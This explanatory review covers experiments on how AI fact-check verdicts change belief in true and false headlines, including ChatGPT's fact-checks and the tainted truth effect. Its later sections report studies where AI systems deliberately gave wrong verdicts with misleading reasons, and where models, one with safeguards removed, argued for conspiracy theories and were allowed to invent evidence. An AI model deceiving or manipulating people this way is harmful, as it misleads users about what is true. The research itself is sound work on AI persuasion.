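# How confidently worded AI fact-checks change what people believe

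## AI fact-check verdicts and how their effect on belief is measured

An AI fact-check is an AI system's assessment of whether a claim is true. The verdict is its conclusion, which can be true, false or undecided. Undecided verdicts use words such as "unsure", "unverifiable" or "unproven". Some AI fact-checks give only a verdict. In the experiment behind *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), participants rated political headlines that carried a credibility label from an AI system. The label gave a category rather than a percentage because people commonly see simplified cues of this kind on digital platforms.

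Other AI fact-checks are closer to a conversation. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two chatbots on the language model GPT 5.1 and connected them to live web search. They instructed each chatbot to open with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", keep its answer under 300 words, cite at least three sources and end with a question that encouraged the user to continue. Participants could ask as many questions about a headline as they liked.

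People get such answers from chatbots, search engines and social media. About half of US adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The article also includes cases of chatbots getting voting facts wrong. Search engines show AI answers even to people who have never opened a chatbot. Sixty percent of US adults read AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results, according to *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026). On the social media platform X, users can mention the chatbot accounts Grok or Perplexity and get a reply.

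Only 8% of US adults ask AI chatbots about elections, according to Van Green (2026) in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. Fact-checking was among these users' most common purposes in that survey of 5,273 people, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Meanwhile, some platforms have cut back on human checking. In 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, replaced its professional fact-checkers with notes from ordinary users. This change prompted Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026) to review the evidence on both approaches in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*.

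### What a verdict carries

A verdict has a direction (which way it rules) and a stated confidence, which comes from its wording. A hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", signals doubt, and a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", signals certainty. An answer with neither is a plain statement. A verdict may also come with reasons, including any web pages it cites, and a named source, which is the person, organisation or machine that readers understand to have issued it.

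The table below shows replies to an invented headline, "State to end free school lunches in September". Each row after the first changes one element of the first reply and keeps the other three the same.

| What changes | Text of the reply | Name on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "This is false." | AI fact-check |
| Direction | "This is true." | AI fact-check |
| Stated confidence | "I'm certain this is false." | AI fact-check |
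| Reasons | "This is false. The state budget pays for the lunches until next June." | AI fact-check |
| Named source | "This is false." | Independent fact-checkers |

If readers are randomly shown either the top reply or the one with the budget sentence, any difference in their belief comes from that sentence. The effect of the verdict's direction, true or false, is harder to isolate when a reply includes reasons, because a sentence about money still in the budget cannot support "This is true". Researchers then have to use labels without reasons, or write new reasons for the opposite verdict and accept that both the verdict and the reasons have changed.

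Some experiments vary a single element. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* compared a group told that an automated fact-checker was about as accurate as the best systems of the time with a group told that it was nearly perfect. Other experiments vary the source named on a warning label. The evidence on which source works best is mixed, according to *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024). In one experiment it cites, labels attributed to fact-checkers deterred people from sharing false stories more than labels attributed to news media, the public or AI did.

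Many experiments change several elements at once. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compared fact-checks by ChatGPT with fact-checks by people. The two sets differed in text and accuracy, and only the ChatGPT group learned who had written theirs. Any of these differences could explain a gap between the groups. He and colleagues' chatbots combined a verdict, reasons, citations and conversation, so the results measure their combined effect. This is a fair way to test a product, but it cannot show how much of the effect a one-word label would have had alone.

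### Belief, trust, sharing and reliance

In these experiments, belief means a participant's judgment that a claim is accurate. DeVerna and colleagues asked for a yes or no, while other researchers use graded scales, and the choice of scale affects the results. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people appeared worse at telling true news from false on yes/no scales than on four-point scales. The reason is not clear, so a result on one scale can't easily be converted to another.

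Trust is a looser measure of belief than rated accuracy, because a person can trust a headline somewhat without being ready to call it accurate. In a study by He and colleagues, participants rated how much they trusted the information in a headline on a five-point scale from "completely distrust" to "completely trust". Trust in the headline is also distinct from trust in the fact-checker, which some researchers measure separately.

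Sharing intention is a participant's statement that they would share an item. It differs from observed sharing because saying "yes" in a survey has no consequences and no friend sees the post. Asking about accuracy can change what people are willing to share, so DeVerna and colleagues asked one group whether they believed the items and another whether they would share them.

Reliance means acting on an AI answer instead of checking it or keeping one's own view, and overreliance means relying on an answer that is wrong. A parent about to repost the school lunch story relies on the AI if they see "This is false" and drop the story without looking at the state's budget. If the story was true, this is overreliance. Belief scores measure reliance only in part, because someone may move two points toward a wrong verdict on a rating scale and still look the matter up before doing anything.

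Whether it is sensible to rely on AI verdicts depends on how accurate they are and how well their wording reflects that accuracy. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a system gives 50 verdicts at 80% confidence, its calibration at that level is good when 40 of them are right. If only 30 are right, the stated confidence was too high. To check the calibration of verdicts given in words, someone must first decide what percentage a phrase like "probably false" stands for.

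### Discernment

A fact-check that makes people doubt false claims looks like a success, but so would a general warning to believe nothing. Researchers therefore look at true claims as well, and combine the two in a measure called discernment:

Discernment = (true claims believed ÷ true claims shown) − (false claims believed ÷ false claims shown)

The score is the proportion of true claims a person believes minus the proportion of false claims they believe. Someone who believes every true claim and no false ones scores 1, or 100 percentage points, while someone who believes everything or nothing scores 0. To measure sharing, researchers make the same calculation using the claims people say they would share. On graded scales, they subtract the average rating of the false claims from the average rating of the true ones.

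Suppose participants see 20 true and 20 false headlines. Without fact-checks, they believe on average 12 of the true ones (60%) and 8 of the false ones (40%), so their discernment, the difference between the two, is 20 points. With fact-checks, they believe 9 true ones (45%) and 5 false ones (25%). The 15-point fall in belief in false headlines would look like an improvement on its own, but belief in true headlines has fallen by just as much, so discernment is still 20 points. If belief in true headlines had dropped to 8 out of 20 (40%), discernment would have fallen to 15 points.

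In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong social media posts with fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. They then asked the participants to rate true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, most of the interventions lowered belief in both the false claims and the true ones. The effects in Hong Kong were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

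Discernment is the gap between average belief in true news and average belief in false news, so it does not change if belief in both falls by the same amount. Pfänder and Altay therefore measure scepticism separately. They illustrate the method with average ratings of 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news on a scale from 0 to 1, which give a discernment of 0.24. Perfect ratings would be 1 for true news and 0 for false news, so the errors are 0.40 and 0.36, and people err slightly more by doubting true stories than by accepting false ones. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to improve discernment by raising belief in true news than by lowering belief in false news.

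The standard measure also gives true and false claims equal weight, and experiments usually include equal numbers of each. Real news feeds contain far more true items than false ones. In a feed of 95 true stories and 5 false ones, a 15-point drop in belief in every story would remove about 14 true beliefs and less than one false belief.

### Comparing people, and separating right verdicts from wrong ones

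In a between-subjects experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to see different versions and then compare the groups. DeVerna and colleagues divided 2,159 people this way, with control groups who saw headlines without fact-checks. Since the groups differ only by chance at first, a large enough difference at the end must come from what they saw. But people's initial beliefs vary a great deal, so this design needs many participants to detect a modest effect.

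A within-subjects experiment compares each person with themselves. In a study by He and colleagues, 705 participants rated their trust in eight headlines, discussed the headlines with a chatbot and rated them again. The outcome was the change between the two ratings. This design removes the differences between people, so smaller samples suffice. But ratings can also change because participants thought the headline over or guessed that the researchers hoped to see a change. A between-subjects control group guards against this, because its members answer the same question once, under the same conditions, without a fact-check.

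Neither design helps much if researchers average over right and wrong verdicts. Suppose a right verdict raises belief in a true headline by 10 points and a wrong one lowers it by 15. If a share *a* of the verdicts is right, the average effect is 10*a* − 15(1 − *a*). At *a* = 0.6, that is 6 − 6 = 0. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that readers ignored the AI, when they had followed it whether it was right or wrong. With a more accurate AI, the average would be positive even if readers responded to its verdicts in the same way.

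For this reason, both research teams split their results. DeVerna et al. sorted headlines by whether they were true or false and whether ChatGPT was correct, incorrect or unsure. He et al. analysed true and false headlines separately and compared the effects of the chatbots' "True", "False" and "Unverifiable" verdicts within each group. Undecided verdicts need their own category because they are neither right nor wrong about the claim, and readers may still take them as a hint.

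The effects of right and wrong verdicts are hard to compare because the verdicts are attached to different headlines. An AI system does not make mistakes at random, and the headlines it gets wrong may be stranger, newer or less plausible than the rest. Comparing the same headline with and without its verdict still gives a fair estimate of that verdict's effect. To compare right and wrong verdicts more reliably, researchers can write one of each for every headline and randomly assign which one each participant sees.

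### The record of human fact-checks

Human fact-checks usually move belief toward the truth. Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, combined 30 studies with 20,963 participants and found an average improvement of 0.29 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The effect was weaker when the fact-check used a graded "truth scale" or refuted only part of a claim. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, analysed 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. According to the summary in Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), warning labels cut belief in false posts by 27.6% and sharing intention by 24.7%; among people who distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. He and colleagues report in their review of this literature that partisanship sometimes changes the size of a correction's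 effect, but that people across parties generally update in the right direction and rarely become more attached to the false claim. According to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, corrections reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, and giving a detailed reason makes them more effective. It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Brandtzaeg and colleagues describe the effects as moderate and often short-lived, and in the American part of the experiment by Hoes and colleagues, they had disappeared a week later.

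People also follow fact-checks that are wrong. The tainted truth effect is the loss of belief in accurate content after a warning or verdict wrongly marks it as false. The name comes from research on eyewitness memory, where misplaced warnings about a source led people to reject correct details along with doubtful ones. He and colleagues cite experiments in which mistaken warning labels lowered trust in accurate news. Likewise, if the state really is ending free school lunches, the verdict "This is false" would lower belief in the invented headline. This effect differs from the general wariness that Hoes and colleagues observed, which spread to true claims even when they had not been mislabeled. Most work on fact-checking concerns false claims, as *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* points out, and comparatively little examines how fact-checks affect belief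 in true ones.

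## ChatGPT verdicts on forty political headlines

In an experiment published in PNAS in December 2024, DeVerna and colleagues tested how ChatGPT's fact-checks affect belief in true and false headlines. ChatGPT recognised most of the false headlines, but people who read its fact-checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks improved this ability by about 18 points. The ChatGPT answers date from January 2023 and came from a version of GPT-3.5 that is no longer available. Their accuracy is therefore only of historical interest, but the experiment is still useful evidence of how readers respond to right, wrong and undecided verdicts.

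### Participants, headlines and fact-checks

*Artificial intelligence is ineffective and potentially harmful for fact checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) first reported the results, which covered 1,548 people in the United States and included no comparison with human fact-checks. Reviewers asked for one, so the researchers added 611 people in 2024, for a total of 2,159. The survey company Qualtrics matched the sample to the US population by gender, age, race, education and party.

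The belief group, with 1,049 people, answered yes or no when asked whether they believed the claim in each headline. The sharing group, with 1,110, answered yes or no when asked whether they would consider sharing the story online. Both groups saw the same 40 headlines in random order, laid out like Facebook posts. Each group had four conditions:

- The control condition showed headlines without fact-checks.
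- The "forced" condition showed ChatGPT's fact-check below every headline.
- The "optional" condition let people choose, for each headline, whether to see ChatGPT's fact-check.
- The human condition showed a human fact-check below every headline.

Half the headlines were true and half were false, and each half contained equal numbers of stories favourable to Democrats and to Republicans. The false ones came from the fact-checking website Snopes. Most had begun as satire, and many were far-fetched, such as the claim that Donald Trump had threatened to sue the Founding Fathers. The true ones were ordinary political news from outlets such as the *New York Times* and Fox News.

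The researchers opened a new ChatGPT session to fact-check each headline. They told ChatGPT that they had seen the claim that day, asked, "Do you think that this is likely to be true?" and used its first answer. Participants in the ChatGPT conditions knew that the fact-checks came from ChatGPT, and the survey's introduction warned that ChatGPT was "not perfect and may not always provide accurate information".

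### ChatGPT's answers

ChatGPT replied in paragraphs, without a "True" or "False" label. Three of the researchers independently classified the verdict in each reply as "true", "false" or "unsure", and the majority classification was used. ChatGPT's verdict was "false" for 18 of the 20 false headlines and "unsure" for the other two. For the 20 true headlines, it was "true" for only three, "false" for four and "unsure" for 13. ChatGPT was therefore right about 21 of the 40 headlines.

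The true stories were from August and September 2022, but ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021. A model cannot recognise events that happened after its training, which DeVerna and colleagues call the "breaking news problem". The false stories were mostly older, and ChatGPT could reject many of them without any information about the news. In its reply about the Founding Fathers, for example, it wrote that it is impossible to sue dead people.

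ChatGPT was undecided about most of the true stories because it lacked information. When asked about a former New York police officer's ten-year prison sentence for his part in the Capitol riot, it answered that this was possible but that it had no information. In other replies, it treated its lack of information as evidence against the story. One true headline reported that Digital World Acquisition Corp, which planned to merge with Trump's media company, had urged its shareholders to delay the merger. ChatGPT replied that it was not aware of any such company and that Trump was not involved in a media company.

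The researchers' three categories cover replies of very different strength. For a headline about Trump's promise to pardon some of the Capitol rioters, they counted a reply as "false" even though it stated only that he had made no recent public statements about pardons as of 2021. A careful reader might have concluded that ChatGPT was out of date. A "true" verdict could also be tentative, such as the one on President Biden's warning about Trump-led extremism, which began with "It is possible that". Nearly all the replies, to true and false headlines alike, included advice to check credible sources, so that advice didn't help readers tell the two apart.

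In 2024, the researchers put the original question to GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's programming interface, and it gave undecided replies on 31 of the 40 headlines. When they allowed only "True" or "False", it again labeled 18 of the false headlines false, but it also labeled 13 of the true ones false. That number fell to 12 when they also asked for reasons. Forcing this model to answer true or false would therefore have turned many of its undecided replies into wrong verdicts.

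### Changes in belief

Without fact-checks, participants believed true headlines about 39 percentage points more often than false ones. This gap, called discernment, was 4.5 points smaller in the forced condition (95% confidence interval: 10 points smaller to 0.9 points larger) and 0.3 points smaller in the optional condition. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the human condition, discernment was 18.06 points higher. The interval for the forced condition is consistent with substantial harm from ChatGPT's fact-checks, but with only a small benefit at most.

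The researchers split the results by verdict, comparing the forced and control conditions. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly called false was 12.75 points lower (interval 6.89 to 18.67) among people who saw its replies, which is the tainted truth effect. Belief in the two false headlines on which ChatGPT was undecided was 9.12 points higher (interval 1.69 to 16.35) among people who saw its replies. The main tests found no significant change for the other three combinations of headline and verdict.

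The evidence for the tainted truth effect is stronger. The fall in belief is large compared with its margin of error, and it agrees with earlier experiments on mistaken warning labels. But the result comes from only four headlines, and the replies combined a verdict, reasons and the ChatGPT name, so the experiment cannot show which of these made people doubt the news.

The rise in belief after undecided verdicts comes from two satirical stories. One claimed that a group of Black Trump supporters had used blackface to invent members, and the other that a Trump voter wanted the restaurant chain Taco Bell shut down for being "too Mexican". The confidence interval accounts for differences between participants but not between headlines, so other headlines might have given a different result. ChatGPT's wording may also have contributed, since its reply about Taco Bell began by accepting that someone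 with racist views might want the chain shut down, which readers could have taken as partial confirmation. Undecided replies barely changed belief in the 13 true headlines, and in some other studies, readers took an undecided verdict as a sign that the claim was false.

### Why catching 90% of falsehoods did not help

ChatGPT's 90% success rate is the share of false headlines that it called false. A program that answered "false" to everything would score 100% on this measure, so readers need to know how often a "false" verdict is right. ChatGPT's "false" verdicts were right 18 times out of 22, or 82%.

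That figure would be much lower in a feed with fewer false stories. Suppose ChatGPT made errors at the same rates as in the experiment on a feed of 95 true stories and five false ones. On average, it would call 4.5 of the false stories (90%) and 19 of the true ones (20%) false, so fewer than one in five of its "false" verdicts would be right.

A correct verdict improves discernment only if readers change their minds. The table below uses DeVerna and colleagues' estimates for the forced condition, which differ slightly from the raw figures above because they are adjusted for age and education. The last column multiplies each change in belief by that row's share of the 20 true or 20 false headlines, and reverses the sign for false headlines because more belief in them means less discernment.

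| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number | Change in belief (points) | Effect on discernment (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True | True | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| True | Undecided | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True | False | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| False | False | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False | Undecided | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |
| All | | 40 | | −4.5 |

ChatGPT's 18 correct "false" verdicts should have been its most useful, but people who saw them believed those headlines slightly more than people who didn't. The 2.9-point difference could easily be chance, since its standard error is 3.0 points in the regression that accounts for each person answering many questions. A follow-up comparison gave a much smaller standard error and a significant result, but the researchers left that result out of their main findings because their main tests did not support it. Neither analysis suggests that the correct verdicts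 reduced belief.

The human fact-checks were right about all 20 false headlines, but in the adjusted results they too lowered belief in them by only about one point compared with the control condition. They raised belief in true headlines by 17 points. Almost all of their benefit came from confirming true headlines, which ChatGPT did for only three of the 20.

Even accurate human fact-checks did surprisingly little to reduce belief in false headlines, given that warning labels usually have a clear effect. The survey's attention check may be part of the reason. It was an invented headline stating that the sky is yellow, and the instructions told participants in advance to answer "Yes" to it. The researchers excluded everyone who got this wrong, which was between 50% and 67% of participants in the seven groups with usable records. But a person who clicked "Yes" to everything would have passed.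 If many such people remained in the sample, they would have reported believing false headlines regardless of the fact-checks, making the effects of the fact-checks look smaller than they were.

### Willingness to share

In the control condition, people were only about 8.5 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones. ChatGPT's fact-checks narrowed this gap by 0.4 points in the forced condition and 0.7 points in the optional condition, but neither difference was significant. Human fact-checks widened it by 8.98 points. This figure and the 18.06-point figure for belief are both gains in discernment, the gap between true and false headlines, but Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, describes them as increases in belief in true headlines and willingness to share them.

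When ChatGPT correctly called a true headline true, willingness to share it rose by 11.09 points. DeVerna and colleagues consider this encouraging, though it comes from three headlines. Willingness to share the two false headlines on which ChatGPT was undecided rose by 9.77 points, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

Some of the 11-point rise for correctly confirmed headlines may have come from a greater willingness to share anything. In the adjusted figures, willingness to share was higher in the forced condition for every combination of headline and verdict, including a rise of 4.7 points for false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The average increase was between four and five points for both true and false headlines, although this general rise was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

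Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly called false fell by about 12 points, but willingness to share them did not fall. A change in belief is therefore a poor guide to a change in sharing. The two figures come from different people, however, so they cannot show what any one person would do after losing confidence in a story.

### People who chose to see the fact-checks

In the optional condition, belief in false headlines was 29 points higher when people chose to see ChatGPT's fact-check than when they did not. Belief in true headlines differed by only 1.5 points. In the sharing group, people who saw the fact-checks were 34 points more willing to share true headlines and 38 points more willing to share false ones.

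These gaps are not the effect of the fact-checks, because participants chose which ones to see. The instructions suggested asking ChatGPT when unsure, and people are more likely to be unsure about a false story if they find it somewhat believable.

Suppose 100 people see a false headline and 30 of them are inclined to believe it. Fifteen of those 30 ask for a fact-check, as do ten of the 70 who doubt the headline. The fact-check correctly calls the headline false and persuades five of the 15 believers. Now ten of the 25 people who saw the fact-check believe the headline (40%), compared with 15 of the 75 who did not see it (20%). The fact-check has reduced the number of believers from 30 to 25, but the people who saw it are still twice as likely to believe the headline as those who did not.

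DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not causal. They suggest that some participants had already made up their minds and then disregarded the fact-check. The gaps could also come from people who clicked "Yes" to everything. The offer of a fact-check was a yes/no question too, so these people would have asked to see every fact-check and then said they believed or would share every headline. This would make the gap in belief larger for false headlines, because most other participants believed the true ones anyway.

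However, for the four true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly called false, people who asked to see the fact-check were about 17 points less likely to believe the story. This matches the drop in the forced condition, where participants had no choice, and suggests that the fact-check influenced at least some of those who asked for it.

Participants were assigned to conditions at random, so the fair comparison is between everyone in the optional condition, whether or not they asked for fact-checks, and everyone in the control condition. In that comparison, offering ChatGPT's fact-checks had no detectable effect on discernment in belief or sharing.

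### Was it the AI or the errors?

The human fact-checks were more accurate and much clearer than ChatGPT's, so their 18-point gain does not show that people are more willing to listen to a human than to an AI. They were right about all 40 headlines, because one of the researchers wrote them after reading the articles, while ChatGPT was right about 21. Each human fact-check began by stating whether the claim was true or false, and those on true headlines also described the publisher as "reputable and trustworthy".

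Only the ChatGPT groups knew the source of their fact-checks, so a dislike of AI could explain some of the difference. However, attitudes towards AI did not significantly change the effect of ChatGPT's fact-checks on discernment. DeVerna and colleagues recommend a dedicated study of how naming the source affects readers.

The control and ChatGPT data are also from March 2023, while the human data are from March to June 2024, when participants may have been more familiar with some of the true stories. Random assignment could not balance differences between people recruited a year apart. In the sharing group, participants in the human condition also failed the attention check significantly more often than those in the control condition (60% against 50%). These problems make the exact size of the human advantage uncertain, though they seem unlikely to account for all of the 18-point gain.

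Accuracy is probably the main reason for the gap, since ChatGPT confirmed so few true headlines, but its hedged wording may also have contributed. When ChatGPT did call a true headline true, belief rose by an estimated 4.8 points, compared with an average of 17 points for true headlines with human fact-checks. The ChatGPT estimate is based on only three headlines, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with readers giving less weight to a verdict that began with "It is possible that" than to one that began with "The above claim is True".

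DeVerna and colleagues have published their data and code, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the belief results in *Beyond AI advice*, as part of a study of how to combine human and AI judgments. There appears to be no direct replication with the same headlines. In the closest later experiment, by He and colleagues, chatbots that searched the web raised trust in true headlines when they labelled them correctly. However, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* that even models with web search and reasoning needed selected background material to check political claims reliably.

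## False verdicts with and without reasons

DeVerna and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT's wrong verdicts lowered belief on their own or because of the reasons that came with them. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*. They prepared a right and a wrong verdict for every statement, and showed some participants only the verdicts and others the verdicts with a reason. Wrong verdicts alone changed belief considerably, and adding reasons increased the effect for news headlines but not for trivia.

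### One headline in four versions

The 1,192 US participants each rated 20 statements on a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. The researchers randomly assigned 589 people to news headlines and the others to trivia. About half of each group saw only verdicts, and the rest saw verdicts with reasons. Everyone received roughly equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts and learned only at the end that some had been deliberately false.

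The language model GPT-3 wrote the reasons. For each headline, the researchers had it complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because". They ranked the results by relevance and lack of repetition, checked the facts and logic themselves, and kept 28 headlines, each with one reason for the right verdict and one for the wrong one. The misleading reasons were therefore chosen for quality, unlike the unintended errors in ordinary AI explanations.

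One false headline claimed that the healthcare organisation Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2. The table shows its four versions.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | "This is FALSE" | "This is FALSE", because Planned Parenthood had said nothing about such an event |
| Wrong verdict | "This is TRUE" | "This is TRUE", because Planned Parenthood was launching a bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology" |

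All four verdicts are plain statements, so the experiment varied the verdict's direction and whether it gave reasons, but not its stated confidence.

### Effects on belief

The published version, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, concentrates on the 589 people who rated headlines. It reports that wrong verdicts without reasons raised belief in false headlines (a coefficient of 0.71) and lowered belief in true ones (−1.72), and that reasons added to both effects (0.32 and −0.72). All four results are statistically significant, but the two negative numbers are easy to misread. They are interaction terms, which measure changes in the gap between true and false headlines. Adding up the regression coefficients gives the average rating in each condition:

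| Headline | Verdict | Verdict only | With a reason |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| False | Right | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | Wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | Right | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | Wrong | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Belief in true headlines was 1.01 points lower with a wrong verdict than with a right one (2.61 against 3.62). The difference was 1.41 points when the verdicts came with reasons. Discernment, the gap between belief in true headlines and belief in false ones, was 1.72 points lower with wrong verdicts than with right ones (0.22 against 1.94). When the wrong verdicts came with reasons, discernment was −0.28, so people rated the false headlines slightly higher than the true ones.

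Adding reasons raised discernment by 0.22 points when the verdict was right and lowered it by 0.50 when the verdict was wrong. If a share *a* of an AI system's verdicts is right, adding reasons changes discernment by 0.22*a* − 0.50(1 − *a*). On these figures, reasons would help readers if the system is right more than about 69% of the time and harm them if it is less accurate. The calculation assumes that the system is equally accurate on true and false headlines, and that people respond to each verdict as they did in an experiment where half the verdicts were wrong. People who rarely catch an AI system making mistakes might follow its wrong verdicts more readily.

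Wrong verdicts without reasons had a larger effect on trivia than on headlines. People who saw them rated false trivia statements about one point higher than true ones. Adding reasons made no significant difference for trivia. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less convincing about trivia because less is at stake. It may also matter that most people don't know whether the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators, so they have nothing to weigh against the verdict. A headline about the execution of former vice president Dick Cheney, by contrast, sounds wrong even to someone who hasn't looked it up.

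### Differences between people

The cognitive reflection test measures whether people stop to question the first answer that comes to mind. In earlier research, people with high scores were better at telling true news from false. In this experiment, Danry and colleagues found no significant evidence that high scorers resisted wrong verdicts better, whether or not the verdicts came with reasons. They used only three test questions, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

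Wrong verdicts had a larger effect on people who trusted AI more. For each standard deviation of additional trust, a wrong verdict without reasons raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.35 points. The extra effect of reasons was about the same at every level of trust. But participants answered the trust questions after the task, so being persuaded by the AI may have increased their trust in it.

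Participants also rated their own knowledge of each topic. In Danry and colleagues' full model, each additional standard deviation of self-rated knowledge went with 0.18 points less belief in false headlines among people who saw right verdicts with reasons, but only 0.05 points less among those who saw wrong verdicts with reasons. The misleading reasons removed most of the advantage that went with feeling knowledgeable, but people who felt knowledgeable still did not believe the false headlines more than others did. This is a weaker conclusion than the paper's suggestion that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more susceptible to false headlines backed by misleading reasons.

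### Reasons that do not support the verdict

In this experiment, a reason is logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict is right. One true headline reported that the Florida House had passed a bill creating an election police force. The misleading reason was that the House had never considered such a bill, which, if true, would prove the headline false. The reason about the bus tour is invalid because Planned Parenthood could run the tour without ever announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza".

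The preprint states that invalid reasons increased belief in false headlines, but the coefficient beside that sentence is −0.35, a decrease. The published version corrects this to say that wrong verdicts on false headlines were less convincing with invalid reasons than with valid ones. For true headlines, the difference was not significant.

In Danry and colleagues' regression, a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.57 points compared with a right one, even when the reasons given were invalid. This does not support the statement in their discussion that they found no effect of invalid reasons on belief in false headlines.

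There are also reasons to doubt that logic explains the difference. Only 11 of the 28 headlines were false, four with valid misleading reasons and seven with invalid ones. The seven included some of the most far-fetched stories, such as Cheney's hanging at Guantánamo Bay, so people may have resisted the headlines themselves rather than the arguments for them. The published table also lists all 11,780 headline ratings, although according to the text, the analysis used only ratings made with reasons present. If the table is correct, about half of the ratings came from people who never saw the reasons.

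Another analysis in the preprint gives some evidence that readers respond to the link between reason and verdict. Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how likely the public was to think each misleading reason supported its verdict, and how true the reason would seem. Reasons with higher support scores changed beliefs more, while the scores for apparent truth made no significant difference. The scores are GPT-4's guesses about readers, and the researchers ran the analysis only after seeing the data.

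### Are misleading reasons more persuasive than honest ones?

Danry and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. They base this on how far people moved the slider, in either direction, after seeing a verdict with a reason. For false headlines, people moved it an average of 0.39 points after a correct verdict and 0.68 after a wrong one. For true headlines, the figures were 0.54 and 0.94. Both differences are significant, though the researchers had not preregistered this comparison. They suggest that misleading explanations benefit from novelty and emotional content, as false news does.

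A simpler explanation is that wrong verdicts had more room to change people's ratings, because most people already leaned toward the right answer. In the published averages, those who saw right verdicts with reasons ended at 1.61 for false headlines after moving an average of 0.39 points, so their average starting point cannot have been above 2.0. By the same reasoning, the average for true headlines cannot have started below 3.2.

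Someone who rates a false headline at 2 can move only one point towards a right verdict but three points towards a wrong one. On false headlines, right verdicts with reasons moved people about 39% of the way to the end of the scale, and wrong ones about 23%. On true headlines, where the starting average was about 3.25, the figures were about 31% for right verdicts and 42% for wrong ones. Misleading reasons had no general advantage by this measure, though it is rough because it uses averages rather than each person's starting point.

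The researchers also classified half of the honest reasons as logically invalid. One headline falsely claimed that the US health official Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the honest reason for rejecting it was that Barack Obama had won the prize in 2009. Better evidence for the right verdicts might have changed people's beliefs more.

### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

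A fairer comparison would start with people who have about as much room to move in either direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four studies with 3,996 US adults. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those with ratings between 25 and 75 could take part. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with an AI system instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. An AI fact-checker with web access judged 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

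Unlike an ordinary fact-checker, the AI in these conversations was trying to persuade and replied to the participant's own arguments, and in three of the four studies its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. The results show how well an AI system can argue for a false conclusion when it is trying to, not what happens when an ordinary fact-checker makes a mistake.

The first two studies used GPT-4o, once with its safeguards removed and once in its standard form. The third used the standard model with an instruction to make only accurate arguments. The fourth used leading models from four companies. The table shows the average change in belief, excluding GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to argue for the theories.

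| AI system | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the AI was free to invent evidence, neither arguing for the theories nor arguing against them was consistently more persuasive. In the first two studies, the two effects did not differ significantly. In the fourth study, Claude and Grok moved people further towards the theories than away from them, while Gemini did the reverse.

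Although the averages don't show it, 16% of the people in the first study who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. The scale may also have contributed, because the average starting point was 55, and a person who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but not rise by 40.

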